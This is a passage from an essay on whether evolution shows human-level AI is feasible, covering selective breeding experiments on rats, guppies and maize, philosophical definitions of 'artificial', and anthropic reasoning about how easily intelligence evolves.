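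The choice of founders also has a lasting effect. Suppose a helpful version of a gene makes up 5% of the copies in the original population. Starting again from a single pair cuts the further progress available from such genes to 14% of what it was, mainly because neither founder is likely to carry the helpful version. Pedigree breeds descend from more than one pair, so their problem is milder. Pearson might do better to cross the border collie with many other breeds first, even though average intelligence would fall for a while.

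Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The Total Response to Selection on a Quantitative Trait* compares Robertson's theory with the results of a range of selection experiments. After 50 generations, the gains were slightly smaller than he predicted. His formula is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly progress fades, though the experiments involved simpler traits than intelligence.

In one of the longest tests of selection, breeders in Illinois began selecting maize in 1896 for the oil and protein in its kernels. Such experiments have since passed 100 generations. In the high-oil line, oil rose from about 5% of the kernel to about 20%, far outside the original range. In the low-oil line, it fell almost to zero and could fall no further. Pearson is right, at least, that selection can keep working for a century or more.

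But maize is a favourable case. Its kernels already make oil, so the breeders only had to increase the amount, and a laboratory can measure oil the same way in every generation. A dog breeder would have to produce abilities that the founding dogs lacked, and would have no test for them at the start.

New mutations can replace some of the variation that selection uses up, but only slowly. A common rule of thumb in genetics is that one generation of mutations adds about a thousandth as much variation as differences in the environment cause. Building up a heritability of 0.3 from nothing would then take more than 400 generations, even if none of the new variation were lost. Mutation becomes the main source of progress over thousands of generations, but over Pearson's 100 generations the breeder would depend mostly on genes that dogs already have.

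Someone replying to *Save Humanity! Breed Sapient Octopuses!* argued that intelligence might respond to selection as quickly as tameness did in an experiment with foxes, in which the tamest 20% became the parents of each generation. Another person answered that tameness may be much easier to breed for, because it mostly involves losing a behaviour, and a random mutation is more likely to damage an ability than to create one. That seems right, and it would matter most after the first few dozen generations, once breeders had used the best of the existing genes.

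### Rats bred for mazes

Psychologists began breeding animals for learning ability about a century ago. Tolman (1924) started with 82 white rats and tried to breed a "bright" strain and a "dull" strain. His student Robert Tryon then ran a much longer experiment at Berkeley, and Innis (1992) traces its history in *Tolman and Tryon*. Tryon put each rat through a maze, bred the best performers with one another and the worst with one another, and repeated this with their offspring. Hamilton (1935) compared the brains of the two strains and reports that Tryon had by then run twelve generations through a 17-unit maze that automatically recorded the rats' movements.

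*Tryon's Rat Experiment*, a review of this research, reports that the scores of the bright and dull strains hardly overlapped by the seventh generation. *The Inheritance of Brightness and Dullness in Maze Learning Ability* (Heron, 1941) describes a separate breeding experiment that used an automatic maze and had reached its sixteenth generation.

A well-known objection is that the experimenters' expectations may have affected Tryon's results. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode told students that some ordinary rats were bright and others dull, and the supposedly bright ones did slightly better. *Tryon's Rat Experiment* gives good reasons to think this doesn't explain Tryon's findings. His equipment recorded the runs without anyone handling the rats during the test, and the difference between his strains was far larger than the difference Rosenthal and Fode found.

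Later tests showed that the bright rats' inherited advantage was largely specific to running mazes, and that they were not better at learning in general. A rat with better side vision, less fear of the apparatus or a stronger appetite for the reward may finish a maze with fewer errors, and a breeder who looks only at errors will select for all of these traits.

The same thing could happen to a dog breeder, and more selection would make it worse. At first, a good test may pick out some animals that are more intelligent and others that are merely suited to the test. After fifty generations of breeding the top scorers, the breeder may have dogs that are very good at the test but otherwise ordinary, and could not tell this from the scores alone.

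One remedy is to use many different tests and select for whatever they have in common. Arden and Adams (2016), in *A general intelligence factor in dogs*, gave 68 border collies tasks that involved getting round a barrier, following a pointing gesture and choosing between quantities. Their best-fitting model was a hierarchy, with a general factor above separate factors for different kinds of task. If dogs have such a general ability, it would be a better target for breeders than a maze score.

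It is unclear how far such tests could lead. People can do much more with numbers than choose the larger of two quantities, so the tests would have to become harder as the dogs improved. At some point the breeder would want to select for grammar or planning a week ahead, but perhaps no dog in the population would show any trace of either. Selection can't favour an ability until some animals have a little more of it than others. Until then, the breeder could only hope that it would appear as a by-product of something else.

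### Guppies bred for large brains

Selecting for brain size avoids the need to write a test but creates other problems. Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, bred small tropical fish for brains that were large or small relative to their bodies. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the method, which started with three groups of 75 pairs. The researchers could weigh a brain only by killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first, then measured the parents and used the offspring of the pairs with the largest and smallest brains. This produced three large-brained and three small-brained lines.

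After researchers had bred guppies in opposite directions for two generations, the brains of the large-brained and small-brained lines differed by 9%. Policy Horizons Canada's *Uplift and the ‘grey ceiling’*, a note from a government foresight group, mistakenly describes this gap between the two lines as a 9% increase over typical guppies.

The larger brains seem to have been useful. The researchers trained females to find food beside a card with either two or four symbols, then tested whether the fish swam to the correct card when there was no food. Large-brained females did better. The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe suggested other explanations, such as small-brained fish eating less during training and so having less chance to learn, or large-brained fish preferring one of the cards. Kotrschal and colleagues replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013) that all the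 fish had fed every day, and that untrained fish from the same lines showed no significant difference in preference. These are good replies, but they don't show that the large-brained fish were better at everything. The researchers also reported, from then-unpublished work, that large-brained males learned a maze faster.

The large-brained fish also had smaller guts and fewer offspring. Policy Horizons Canada asks whether drawbacks like these put a "grey ceiling" on the brains that breeders can produce. These drawbacks may explain why wild guppies don't have larger brains, but a breeder can protect animals from some of them. A fish with a small gut that might struggle in a stream may do well in a tank with plenty of food.

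Low fertility is more of a problem, because breeders need surplus offspring to reject. To keep the top 10% and maintain the size of the population, a breeder needs each pair to produce about twenty young that survive to be tested. If the cleverest pairs produce only four, the breeder has to keep half of them, and the gain in the earlier example falls from 0.53 to 0.24 standard deviations per generation. Other drawbacks might vary among species. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, quoted in National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, was wary of extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted to see similar experiments in mammals.

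Someone in the octopus discussion cited the guppies as evidence that the plan could work. If the large-brained lines account for half of the 9% gap, their brains grew by a little over 2% a generation. At that rate, their brains would triple in about fifty generations, and human brains are roughly three times as large as those of chimpanzees.

The guppies did not keep up that pace. *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size* reports a gap of 13.6% in the fourth generation, when steady progress would have made it about 18%, and about 12.5% in the fifth. The shortfall may be partly measurement error, and five generations are too few to show that the fish had reached a limit. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* interprets the rapid, similar response in separate lines as a sign that selection was using genetic differences already present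 in the founders. Early gains from existing differences are a poor guide to how selection will progress once those differences run low.

### The human lineage as a yardstick

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago. At 20 to 25 years per generation, that is roughly 300,000 generations, 3,000 times as many as Pearson allows. If brain size tripled at a steady rate over that period, it grew by less than 0.0004% per generation. The guppies' brains initially changed several thousand times faster.

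So breeding could take fewer than 300,000 generations. Natural selection was not directed towards intelligence. It also favoured traits that helped animals survive disease, famine and harsh climates, and for long periods it may hardly have favoured larger brains at all. A breeder can select for intelligence in every generation and feed the animals through the bad years.

But the human lineage had far more new genetic variation. At the mutation rate given earlier, 300,000 generations are enough to replace the useful variation in a population about 700 times. Pearson's 100 generations would replace less than a quarter of it. Our ancestors also started with the brain of an ape, which was already much closer to a human brain than a dog's is.

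Suppose that deliberate breeding is 100 times as efficient as natural selection was in our ancestors, so that reaching human-level intelligence takes 3,000 generations. Dogs bred every two years would then need 6,000 years, and octopuses bred every six months would need 1,500. These are rough estimates because the 3,000 generations are a guess, which also ignores the dog's worse starting point. If breeding is only ten times as efficient, dogs would need 60,000 years and octopuses 15,000. Chimpanzees would start much closer to human intelligence, but at around 15 years a generation, even 3,000 generations would take 45,000 years.

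Within a century or so, a large, well-run programme could probably produce dogs that outperform almost every dog alive today on a wide range of tests. The experiments on rats, guppies and maize all support this expectation. Breeding human-level dogs in 600 years would require producing a general ability that the founding animals lacked, which none of these experiments has done. The prospects are better over many thousands of years, because mutation has time to contribute. Even then, success would depend on a path of small improvements from a dog's brain to one with human abilities, and nobody knows whether such a path exists.

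A smaller experiment could at least show whether selection improves general ability or only test scores. Researchers could breed mice for performance on a varied set of tasks, then test their descendants on quite different tasks. Mice can produce three or four generations a year, so fifty generations would take about fifteen years.

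## Whether a bred or evolved mind would be an artificial intelligence

Suppose a breeder, over thousands of years, produced an octopus that could follow a mathematical proof and argue about politics. Whether it would be an artificial intelligence depends on what "artificial" means. The word can mean that people made something on purpose, that it is made of non-biological material, or that someone designed it with an understanding of how it works. A car is artificial in all three senses, so in ordinary life we seldom need to separate them. People would have made the octopus on purpose, but it would be made of flesh, and its breeder might know nothing about neurons.

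"Artificial" can also mean fake, as in artificial flowers. *Artificial and Natural Intelligence*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, uses tsunamis to distinguish the artificial from the fake. An earthquake can cause a natural tsunami, and people could cause an artificial one by exploding a bomb in the ocean, but both would be real. A mirage of a tsunami is natural but fake. By the same reasoning, artificial intelligence would be real intelligence that people created. The textbook also holds that nobody can fake intelligence on arbitrary topics, because acting intelligently is being intelligent. Many philosophers would dispute that as a claim about minds, but it is true by definition if human-level intelligence means human-level performance.

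### Cattle, grapes and other living artifacts

In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996), an economist and a pioneer of AI, warns readers not to equate the biological with the natural. He writes that a forest may be natural but a farm certainly isn't, and he calls corn and cattle "artifacts of our ingenuity". They obey the laws of nature, as aeroplanes do, but they are artifacts because people have adapted them to human purposes.

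He lists four marks of the artificial. Human beings put artificial things together, though usually without full forethought. Such things may imitate the look of natural things while lacking some of their properties. We can describe them by their functions and goals, and when we design them we discuss what they should be like as well as what they are like. A dairy cow fits this list well. Farmers produced her by choosing parents over many generations, her function is to give milk, and breeders have firm views on how much she should give. An octopus bred for intelligence would fit equally well, even if its breeder had no theory of intelligence.

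Philosophers often use a stricter definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, the standard one requires that someone made the object intentionally, by modifying some material, and for a purpose. Shavings from a woodcarving aren't artifacts because nobody set out to make them, and a stick that someone throws for a dog isn't one because nobody modified it. The breeder intends to produce cleverer octopuses and presumably wants them for something. But the breeder may not meet the modification condition, because choosing which octopuses mate changes the population without altering any individual octopus. If the maker must modify the individual object, then cattle aren't artifacts either.

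Aristotle instead distinguished natural things, which have their origin in themselves, from crafted things, which have their origin in a craftsman who has their form in mind. An octopus grows from an egg without anyone shaping it, and no breeder has a plan of its brain in mind, so on this test even the cleverest bred octopus would be natural. A neural network that acquires its abilities through training or simulated evolution would also have a weak claim to being artificial, because its programmers set up the process but have no plan of the finished network. The test would therefore exclude much of what people now call AI.

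Domestication doesn't offer a sharp boundary between natural and artificial. The philosopher Helena Siipi describes a range of human influence on living things, from deep-sea organisms, which people affect only indirectly and by accident, to some genetically modified laboratory animals, which result from long product development. Farm animals and crops fall in between. *Produced to Use* reports that people typically consider domesticated animals and cultivated plants natural objects, whereas *Living Organisms* defends calling them "biotic artefacts".

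The anthropologist Dan Sperber (2007), in *Seedless Grapes*, argues that domesticated plants and animals have biological, cultural and artifactual functions at once. A seedless grape seems to have lost its biological function, but it still attracts people, who spread the vine by planting cuttings. Sperber concludes from such cases that "artifact" cannot be a useful theoretical term, which seems too strong. We can draw a useful line through a continuum if we know what we need it for, as the law does when it makes people adults at eighteen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the similar question of what the distinction between artifacts and natural objects is supposed to help us understand.

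### Including organisms but excluding babies

In *A New Definition of “Artificial” for Two Artificial Sciences*, Bianchini (2021) looks for a definition that suits both AI and synthetic biology, the field that builds organisms or their parts in the laboratory. He starts with the broadest definition, whatever humans do. This would include going for a walk and having a baby, so he narrows it to what humans construct, often modelled on something in nature.

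His definition also says that an artificial thing can go on existing and acting in an open-ended environment without human control, because many AI systems and synthetic organisms act on their own. Finally, it lets people construct things by manipulating natural systems and processes, using any materials. The definition therefore seems to cover a bred octopus, because breeding manipulates a natural process and it doesn't matter that the octopus is made of flesh. A gene-edited ape would qualify even more easily.

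Bianchini requires people to have a causal role, but it may be indirect. If people build an AI system and that system builds another, the second one is artificial too. This makes it harder to exclude babies from the definition, since parents have a more direct causal role in producing a child than an engineer has in producing a machine designed by another machine. Only the word "construct" excludes babies, and the definition doesn't specify what constructing involves.

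Choosing among alternatives with a particular result in mind doesn't clearly separate constructors from parents. Breeders choose this way and most parents don't, but some parents who use IVF choose among embryos. If they chose the embryo with the best genetic prospects for intelligence, they would be doing for one generation what the breeder does for thousands, and few people would call their child an artificial intelligence.

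Turing ran into the same trouble in 1950 when he tried to say which machines could take his test. He wanted to allow every kind of engineering technique but exclude "men born in the usual manner". He considered requiring all the engineers to be of the same sex, but thought it was probably possible to grow a complete person from a single skin cell. Doing so would deserve the highest praise as biology, he wrote, but he wouldn't call it constructing a thinking machine. He therefore gave up on allowing every technique and admitted only digital computers.

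Turing also wanted to allow machines that work even though their engineers can't explain how, because the engineers found the design largely by experiment. That seems right, since a definition of AI that required designers to understand their machines would exclude many of today's neural networks and so would not be useful.

### Flesh, machines and software

Drugs, surgery or genetic changes might give a person extraordinary intelligence while leaving them wholly biological, and Chalmers finds it unclear whether such a person would count as AI. For the purposes of his paper, he stipulates that systems with non-biological parts in their cognitive machinery, such as brain implants, do count as artificial. He treats a system as biological if it is based on DNA, a criterion he calls "rough and ready".

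The stipulation suits his purpose of asking whether anything will become far more intelligent than people are today, but it would be a poor definition of AGI. Under it, an ordinary adult with a small memory implant would be an artificial system with human-level intelligence, although almost all of that intelligence came from normal birth and schooling. The conclusion of the evolutionary argument would then be true for a reason unrelated to evolution.

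The DNA criterion also gives odd results. In 1994 the computer scientist Leonard Adleman used strands of DNA to solve a small mathematical problem, finding a route through seven points. The criterion classes his apparatus as biological because it was based on DNA, but it was plainly a computer that someone had built.

The EU's AI Act instead defines an AI system as "machine-based". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which aren't binding, interpret this to include biological or organic systems that provide computational capacity, so neural tissue grown in a laboratory and wired to electrodes could qualify. An octopus probably wouldn't, even though its brain arguably computes, because the guidelines describe AI systems as developed with machines and running on them, and they warn against applying the definition mechanically.

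The strictest of these definitions, from Shulman's slides *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, covers systems that can learn almost any task people can do, that can robustly substitute for human labour, and that people create "in a computer, not the bedroom or a test tube". The last condition excludes children, laboratory-grown brains and, presumably, bred animals.

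The table applies the different senses to six cases.

| Case | Made on purpose | Non-biological material | Designed with understanding | Created in a computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human child | Not by construction | No | No | No |
| Bred octopus | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gene-edited ape | Yes | No | In part | No |
| Lab-grown neural tissue | Yes | No | In part | No |
| Mind evolved in simulation | Yes | Yes | Only the process | Yes |
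| Neural network that arose in nature | No | Unclear | No | No |

The entries for the ape and the tissue are marked "in part" because a scientist may know which gene to change, or how to keep neurons alive in a dish, without knowing how brain tissue or a whole brain produces a thought. A programmer who simulates evolution understands the rules of variation and selection but may not know how the winning network works.

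The idea of a natural neural network comes from *Evolution-Bootstrapped Simulation*, which Bilokon (2024) describes as a lighthearted thought experiment. He asks whether neural networks could have evolved before humans. A network consists of many similar units in repeated layers, so a very short computer program can specify its structure, while a human would require a far longer one. Chemical reactions can in principle carry out any computation, so he suggests that something like a viroid, a small loop of infectious RNA, might have implemented a network without a computer or an engineer. He proposes calling such a network "deep intelligence" because it would not be very artificial.

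Nobody has found such a network, and the argument from simplicity is weaker than it seems. The short program describes only the network's layout, but the network's abilities depend on the strengths of its connections. A large language model has billions of these, and training sets them using an enormous amount of text. Bilokon compares training to physical systems settling into low-energy states, but nature would still have to supply something worth learning and a way to learn it.

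If a natural network and one made in a laboratory were identical in every connection, they could do exactly the same things, but only the laboratory one would be artificial in the sense of "made on purpose". Calling a mind artificial in that sense describes how it originated and implies nothing about its abilities.

### The same argument with two conclusions

Under a broad definition, which counts anything people make on purpose, the evolutionary argument can go like this:

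1. Natural selection produced human-level intelligence without foresight.
2. If natural selection could do that, people could do it by selective breeding, given enough time.
3. An animal that people produce by selective breeding is artificial.
4. Therefore people could produce AGI.

If a breeding programme produced an animal with a human-level mind, that animal would be AGI, and its existence would prove the conclusion without the argument. It is uncertain whether breeding could produce such an animal, but the third premise would be true by definition.

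That premise is false under a narrow definition of AI, which counts only machines. The argument then needs to replace it with the substantial claim that people could build a machine with the abilities that make up human-level intelligence. If that claim is false, breeders might produce brilliant octopuses, but no one could ever build AGI in the narrow sense.

The best case for the new premise is Chalmers's argument from brain emulation, which assumes that computers can simulate small-scale physical processes as closely as we like. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that the AI programs of his day applied explicit rules to symbols, and that human thought doesn't work that way. Chalmers replies that engineers can build other kinds of systems, such as neural networks.

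Much of what intelligence produces is information, which a simulation can also produce. If a simulated mathematician writes out a valid proof, the theorem has a proof, and an engineer can use it. This weakens the objection that a simulation of thinking is no more thinking than a simulated stomach is a stomach. A simulated stomach digests nothing because digestion has to act on actual food. Abilities that require a body, such as opening a jar, would need a robot as well as a program.

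This supports the claim that such a machine is possible, but more is needed to show that people could build one. Tracking every molecule in a brain would take far more computing power than anyone has, so engineers must either find out which details they can leave out or find a different design that does the same job, and they can't learn how to do either from evolution or breeding.

Existing machines provide more direct evidence. GPT-5's full marks for mathematics on Hendrycks and colleagues' test suggest that much of that ability carries over to machines, while its zero for memory storage shows only that one system lacked the ability. A person who accepts the premise because of results like these is relying on evidence from engineering, which doesn't depend on anything we know from breeding animals.

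A human-level octopus would provide a little support of its own, because an octopus's nervous system is organised very differently from ours. Its success would suggest that human-level intelligence doesn't need a human kind of brain. *Save Humanity! Breed Sapient Octopuses!* goes further, claiming that octopuses would offer as close a view as possible of what an artificial intelligence might be like, because they evolved their intelligence by such an alien route. This is doubtful, since octopuses and people both think with living neurons, and an AI system trained on human writing might resemble us in conversation far more than any octopus would.

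Simulated evolution avoids the question of whether a mind's abilities could carry over to a machine, because any human-level mind it produced would run on a computer from the start.

It is a mistake to prove that AGI is feasible in a broad sense that includes bred animals and then assert that it is feasible in the narrow sense of a computer program. Suppose a lecturer argues that breeders could eventually produce a dog with human-level intelligence, and that AGI is therefore feasible, since a bred dog is as much an artifact as a dairy cow. She then tells the programmers in the audience that AGI will be able to do their jobs for the price of electricity. The dog might well learn to program, but it would be a single animal that needs food, and her argument doesn't show that a computer could do the same.

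Shulman and Bostrom avoid this by writing "machine" into the third premise of their argument from problem difficulty. That premise therefore claims both that engineers search at least reasonably well and that machines can have the abilities in question. A critic could accept the first claim and reject the second.

### What the broad definition is good for

The broad version of the argument has some force against people who doubt that anything humans make could be as intelligent as its makers. They may think that makers can put into a product only what they understand, or that real minds must come from nature or God. A bred animal with human-level intelligence would be a strong counterexample to the first claim, because it would have abilities that none of its ancestors had and that its breeders could not explain.

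A doubter might reply that the breeders didn't make the animal's intelligence, because they only chose the parents, and mutation and growth did the rest. There is something to this, but it is an uncomfortable position for anyone who accepts that people make neural networks, since engineers also set up a process that produces most of the result. The doubter would need to explain why setting up a process counts as making something when it happens in a computer but not when it happens in a tank.

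A bred animal would settle this dispute better than ordinary children do. Chalmers mentions that reproduction is currently the standard way of creating human-level intelligence, but parents pass on a kind of mind that already exists, whereas the breeder would have created a new kind through deliberate choices.

Even so, the broad version doesn't address the most common doubts about AI. Someone who thinks no computer could match a human being can accept that octopuses are intelligent without changing their view, because an octopus isn't a computer.

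### Why forecasters want software

Shulman says he cares about computers because people can copy software, run it faster on faster hardware and edit it easily. He expects this to make skilled labour superabundant, which could bring extreme prosperity and cures for diseases, but also instability, conflict or even human extinction.

The ability to copy a program probably makes the largest difference. Suppose it takes twenty years to educate a human-level mind. A breeder who wants a thousand educated animals has to bring up every one of them, and each will eventually die with everything it has learned, whereas the owner of one educated program can make a thousand copies that keep its education. The larger Pacific striped octopus would be especially unsuitable because it lives only about two years, and a human child of that age can't yet hold much of a conversation.

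A copy of a program is cheap only if the computer that runs it is cheap. The first human-level program might need so much hardware that running it would cost more than employing a person, and copying it would then change little at first. But falling hardware prices would reduce the cost of every copy, and there is no similar reason to expect the cost of raising and teaching an animal to fall.

Faster hardware also lets a program think faster. On a computer ten times as fast, it would do a year's thinking in about five weeks. Breeders have no comparable way to speed up neurons, and Chalmers expects any enhanced mind with a biological core to be limited in speed and perhaps in design. He suspects that such minds would be at best a first stage toward systems far more intelligent than people.

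The ability to edit a mind affects how easily people can improve on the first success. Chalmers calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction is not obviously extendible, since, as he points out, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. Breeders can keep selecting, but they have to wait a generation to see the result of each choice. A programmer can change one copy of a program, test it against the original and keep the better one, perhaps on the same day.

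All these advantages come from being software, and a mind could be non-biological without having them. Engineers might build an electronic brain whose connections changed as it learned but could not be read out. Nobody could copy what it knew, so a second one would have to learn everything from the start, as the first did. Laboratory-grown tissue would have the same problem, even if European law treated it as a machine. Shulman's phrase "in a computer" is therefore a better criterion than being non-biological for someone forecasting wages or the pace of research.

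## Why our own existence does not show that intelligence evolves easily

Both of Shulman and Bostrom's arguments depend on the premise that human intelligence didn't take extraordinary luck to evolve. The fact that intelligence appeared during life's roughly four billion years on Earth doesn't show this, because if it had not appeared here, nobody would be here to notice.

Shulman illustrates the problem with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way by listening to echoes. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to find no animals that have it, so these animals are good evidence that it isn't. The same reasoning about intelligence is suspect, because intelligent creatures always find that intelligence evolved on their planet. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observations can be made only from places where observers exist.

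### Hard, Non-hard and Bayes' rule

Shulman and Bostrom state the problem precisely with two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, there is a smooth path to human brains, and most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, only one in 10^1000 planets with life does. For the arithmetic, it is enough to assume a rate of one in ten in the Non-hard scenario.

We use Bayes' rule to update the odds between two such hypotheses when we get evidence. We multiply the odds we started with by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other.

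Suppose an astronomer picks a planet with life at random, sends a probe and finds a civilisation. The probability of this is 1/10 if Non-hard is true and 1/10^1000 if Hard is true, so the likelihood ratio is 10^999 in favour of Non-hard. But we observe Earth as members of a civilisation that evolved here, not as astronomers who picked it at random from the planets with life. Under either hypothesis, the members of any evolved civilisation will find, with probability 1, that intelligence evolved on their planet. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and someone who gave Non-hard a 50% chance before considering our existence should still give it 50% afterwards.

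This doesn't show that intelligence was hard to evolve. It only removes one reason for thinking that it wasn't.

The objection also depends on the size of the universe. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, notes that people who reason this way require the theory on which life is rare to make it likely that at least one intelligent observer exists somewhere. According to Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, the observable universe has about 5 × 10^20 rocky planets. Even if all of them had life, the chance that any produced intelligence under Hard would be about 5 in 10^980. If the observable universe were all there is, our existence would therefore be overwhelming evidence against Hard. The objection works only if the universe is about 10^979 times as large. This is more plausible than it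 sounds, because current observations suggest that space is flat or nearly flat, which would make the universe either very large or infinite. If the odds against intelligence were only 10^15 to one, the planets in the observable universe would be enough.

### Ten people or a thousand

Not everyone accepts that the likelihood ratio is 1, because philosophers disagree about how to treat the fact that one exists. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two main rules with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. He creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a separate numbered room. You are one of these people and know how the experiment works, but you can't see your room number yet. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

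Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of all the actual observers in some group, called your reference class. Here the group is everyone in the rooms. However the coin landed, everyone in the group is in a room and doesn't know its number, so being in that situation is no evidence about the coin, and the probability of heads stays at 1/2. Now you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. This was certain if the coin landed heads, but had a chance of only 10 in 1,000 if it landed tails. The likelihood ratio is 100 to 1 in favor of heads, so the probability of heads is now 100/101, or about 99%.

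The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule of favouring, other things equal, hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Shulman and Bostrom combine it with SSA and call the result SIA for short. Tails creates a hundred times as many people as heads, so before you know your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely and heads has a probability of 1/101. When you learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads rises to 1/2, because ten people are in that position either way.

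| What you know | Probability of heads under SSA | Probability of heads under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| You are in a room | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| Your room is among the first ten | 100/101 | 1/2 |

SIA may seem strange, since you have learned nothing except that you exist. Shulman makes it more intuitive with the example of a radio show that tosses a coin, then calls one random number from the telephone directory on heads or a hundred on tails. If your phone rings, you should think tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. People who accept SIA treat existing as similar to getting the call. Their opponents can reply that people who don't get a call still exist, unlike people who were never created.

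### Who belongs in the reference class

SSA doesn't require the reference class in the coin toss to include everyone in the rooms. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if the class contains only people who have discovered that they are in one of the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 1/2, because everyone in the class is in your position however the coin landed.

Adding people to the class also changes the answer. Suppose 990 guards patrol the building whether the coin lands heads or tails, and you count them as members. Ten of the 1,000 observers are in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, and ten of 1,990 if it landed tails. Under SSA, the probability of heads is now about 67% instead of 99%, although the guards have nothing to do with the coin.

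Someone who also accepts SIA gets 1/2 however many guards there are. Neal explains why. SIA multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the number of observers in the class. SSA then multiplies it by the share of the class who have your evidence, which means dividing by the size of the class. The class size cancels, so the weight is multiplied only by the number of observers who have exactly your evidence.

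If the reference class contains only human-level minds, SSA gives the likelihood ratio of 1 that the objection from luck relies on. Suppose instead that it contains every animal with experiences, on every planet, and that a planet with life has a million such animals for each person it might produce. Then about one observer in 10^7 is a person if Non-hard is true, but only one in 10^1006 if Hard is true. Finding yourself to be a person would favour Non-hard by 10^999 to 1, as the astronomer with the probe would have concluded. Under SSA, then, the objection from luck depends on leaving animals such as crows out of the reference class. A crow can't wonder how easily intelligence evolves, which is some reason to leave crows out, but philosophers have no agreed rule for deciding what belongs in the class.

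People choose different reference classes, and Bostrom compares this to their choosing different starting probabilities. Neal replies that a starting probability expresses a belief about the world and a choice of reference class does not, so the choice should not affect what we believe about the world. Tomasik also objects, in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, that the choice is arbitrary and that reference classes don't correspond to anything physically real.

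### What follows if SIA is right

Under SIA, our existence is very strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who starts out thinking Hard and Non-hard equally likely should end up thinking Non-hard 10^1000 times as likely, because Non-hard implies that many times as many planets with observers like us. Even if all the other evidence made Hard a trillion trillion times as likely as Non-hard, they should still be willing to risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting on Non-hard.

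But SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours, which includes seeing no aliens and having evolved late, about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence usually took only a hundred million years to evolve, there would be more civilisations in total but fewer that arose as late as ours. So SIA seems to favour a middling difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years and arises on many but not all planets with life.

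The absence of aliens also suggests that intelligence does not evolve easily. Neal supposes that a species spreading at 1% of the speed of light could reach most of the galaxy in around ten million years. If such species were common, one of them would probably have settled the Earth before humans could evolve, or at least made itself known to us.

Neal builds a simple model of this trade-off. Let x be the number of other species we would expect to have interfered with us by now. If the chance that a given species interferes stays the same, making intelligence twice as easy to evolve doubles both x and the chance that someone like you arises. But the probability that no species has interfered is e^−x, which shrinks as x grows. The weight of each level of difficulty is therefore proportional to x·e^−x, which is about 0.01 when x is 0.01, peaks at 0.37 when x is 1, and falls to 0.0005 when x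 is 10. The most favoured level is where we would expect one interfering species, and at that level it isn't surprising to have met none.

Intelligence could be much more common than this if most civilisations never spread through space. Someone who accepts SIA should therefore pay particular attention to pessimistic explanations for why we see no other civilisations, such as that space travel is practically impossible or that civilisations nearly always destroy themselves first. Shulman and Bostrom say that even if that person initially gave such explanations only 0.1% credence, they would end up finding them more likely than the idea that intelligence is extremely rare. Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, studied what these barriers imply for our own future. The Great Filter is whatever stops most lifeless planets from eventually producing a visible, expanding civilisation.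 All three principles that Grace examined imply a higher risk of human extinction than people would otherwise estimate, though SSA gives different results in some cases.

SIA therefore supports a weaker conclusion than one might expect from its enormous numbers. Center on Long-Term Risk simulated a million possible worlds, and the same one best fitted our situation under both SIA and SSA. In this world, about 7,000 expanding civilisations appear in each region the size of our observable universe. Yet life has to pass through five unlikely transitions, each with an average waiting time of 75 billion years, more than five times the present age of the universe. A planet that stayed habitable for five billion years would get through all five about once in a hundred million attempts. SIA rules out odds of one in 10^1000, but it is compatible with odds like these. They would discourage a programmer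 who had to repeat the whole process, though a programmer might be able to skip some of the unlikely transitions, such as the origin of life.

### Simulated observers

So far we have assumed that the old, quiet galaxy we see is real. According to Bostrom's simulation argument, an advanced civilisation might be able to run computer simulations containing people with experiences like ours, and these simulated people could vastly outnumber people on real planets.

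Without SIA, someone can accept this reasoning and still think that we are probably not simulated, for instance because brain simulations might not be conscious. SIA can make even a small chance that we are simulated large, because it multiplies the probability of each possible world by the number of observers in your position. If you give a one-in-a-million chance to a world where simulated people in your position outnumber the real people in rival worlds by a trillion to one, the odds that you live in that world become about a million to one in favour.

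Once there are enough civilisations to claim most of the resources suitable for computing, further civilisations would add few simulated people. SIA therefore no longer favours hypotheses that make intelligence as common as possible, and intelligence can be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. Shulman and Bostrom add that SIA and the simulation hypothesis together support the feasibility of AI directly, because advanced AI would make it easier to create large simulated populations. Anyone who believes that we are simulated already believes that human-level minds can run on a computer, so they have little need for an argument from evolution.

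### A conclusion from the armchair

Many people distrust SIA because it settles large questions about the universe with hardly any observation. Shulman calls the resulting case for easy evolution "almost an a priori argument". Bostrom's well-known example, retold by Neal, is the presumptuous philosopher. Two theories of the universe are equally plausible, but the first predicts ten trillion intelligent species and the second predicts ten. The philosopher declares the first theory a trillion times as likely, and goes on believing it after experiments seem to refute it, because the chance that the experiments were faulty is far greater than one in a trillion. The problem is worse for infinite universes, since under SIA anyone who gives any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it.

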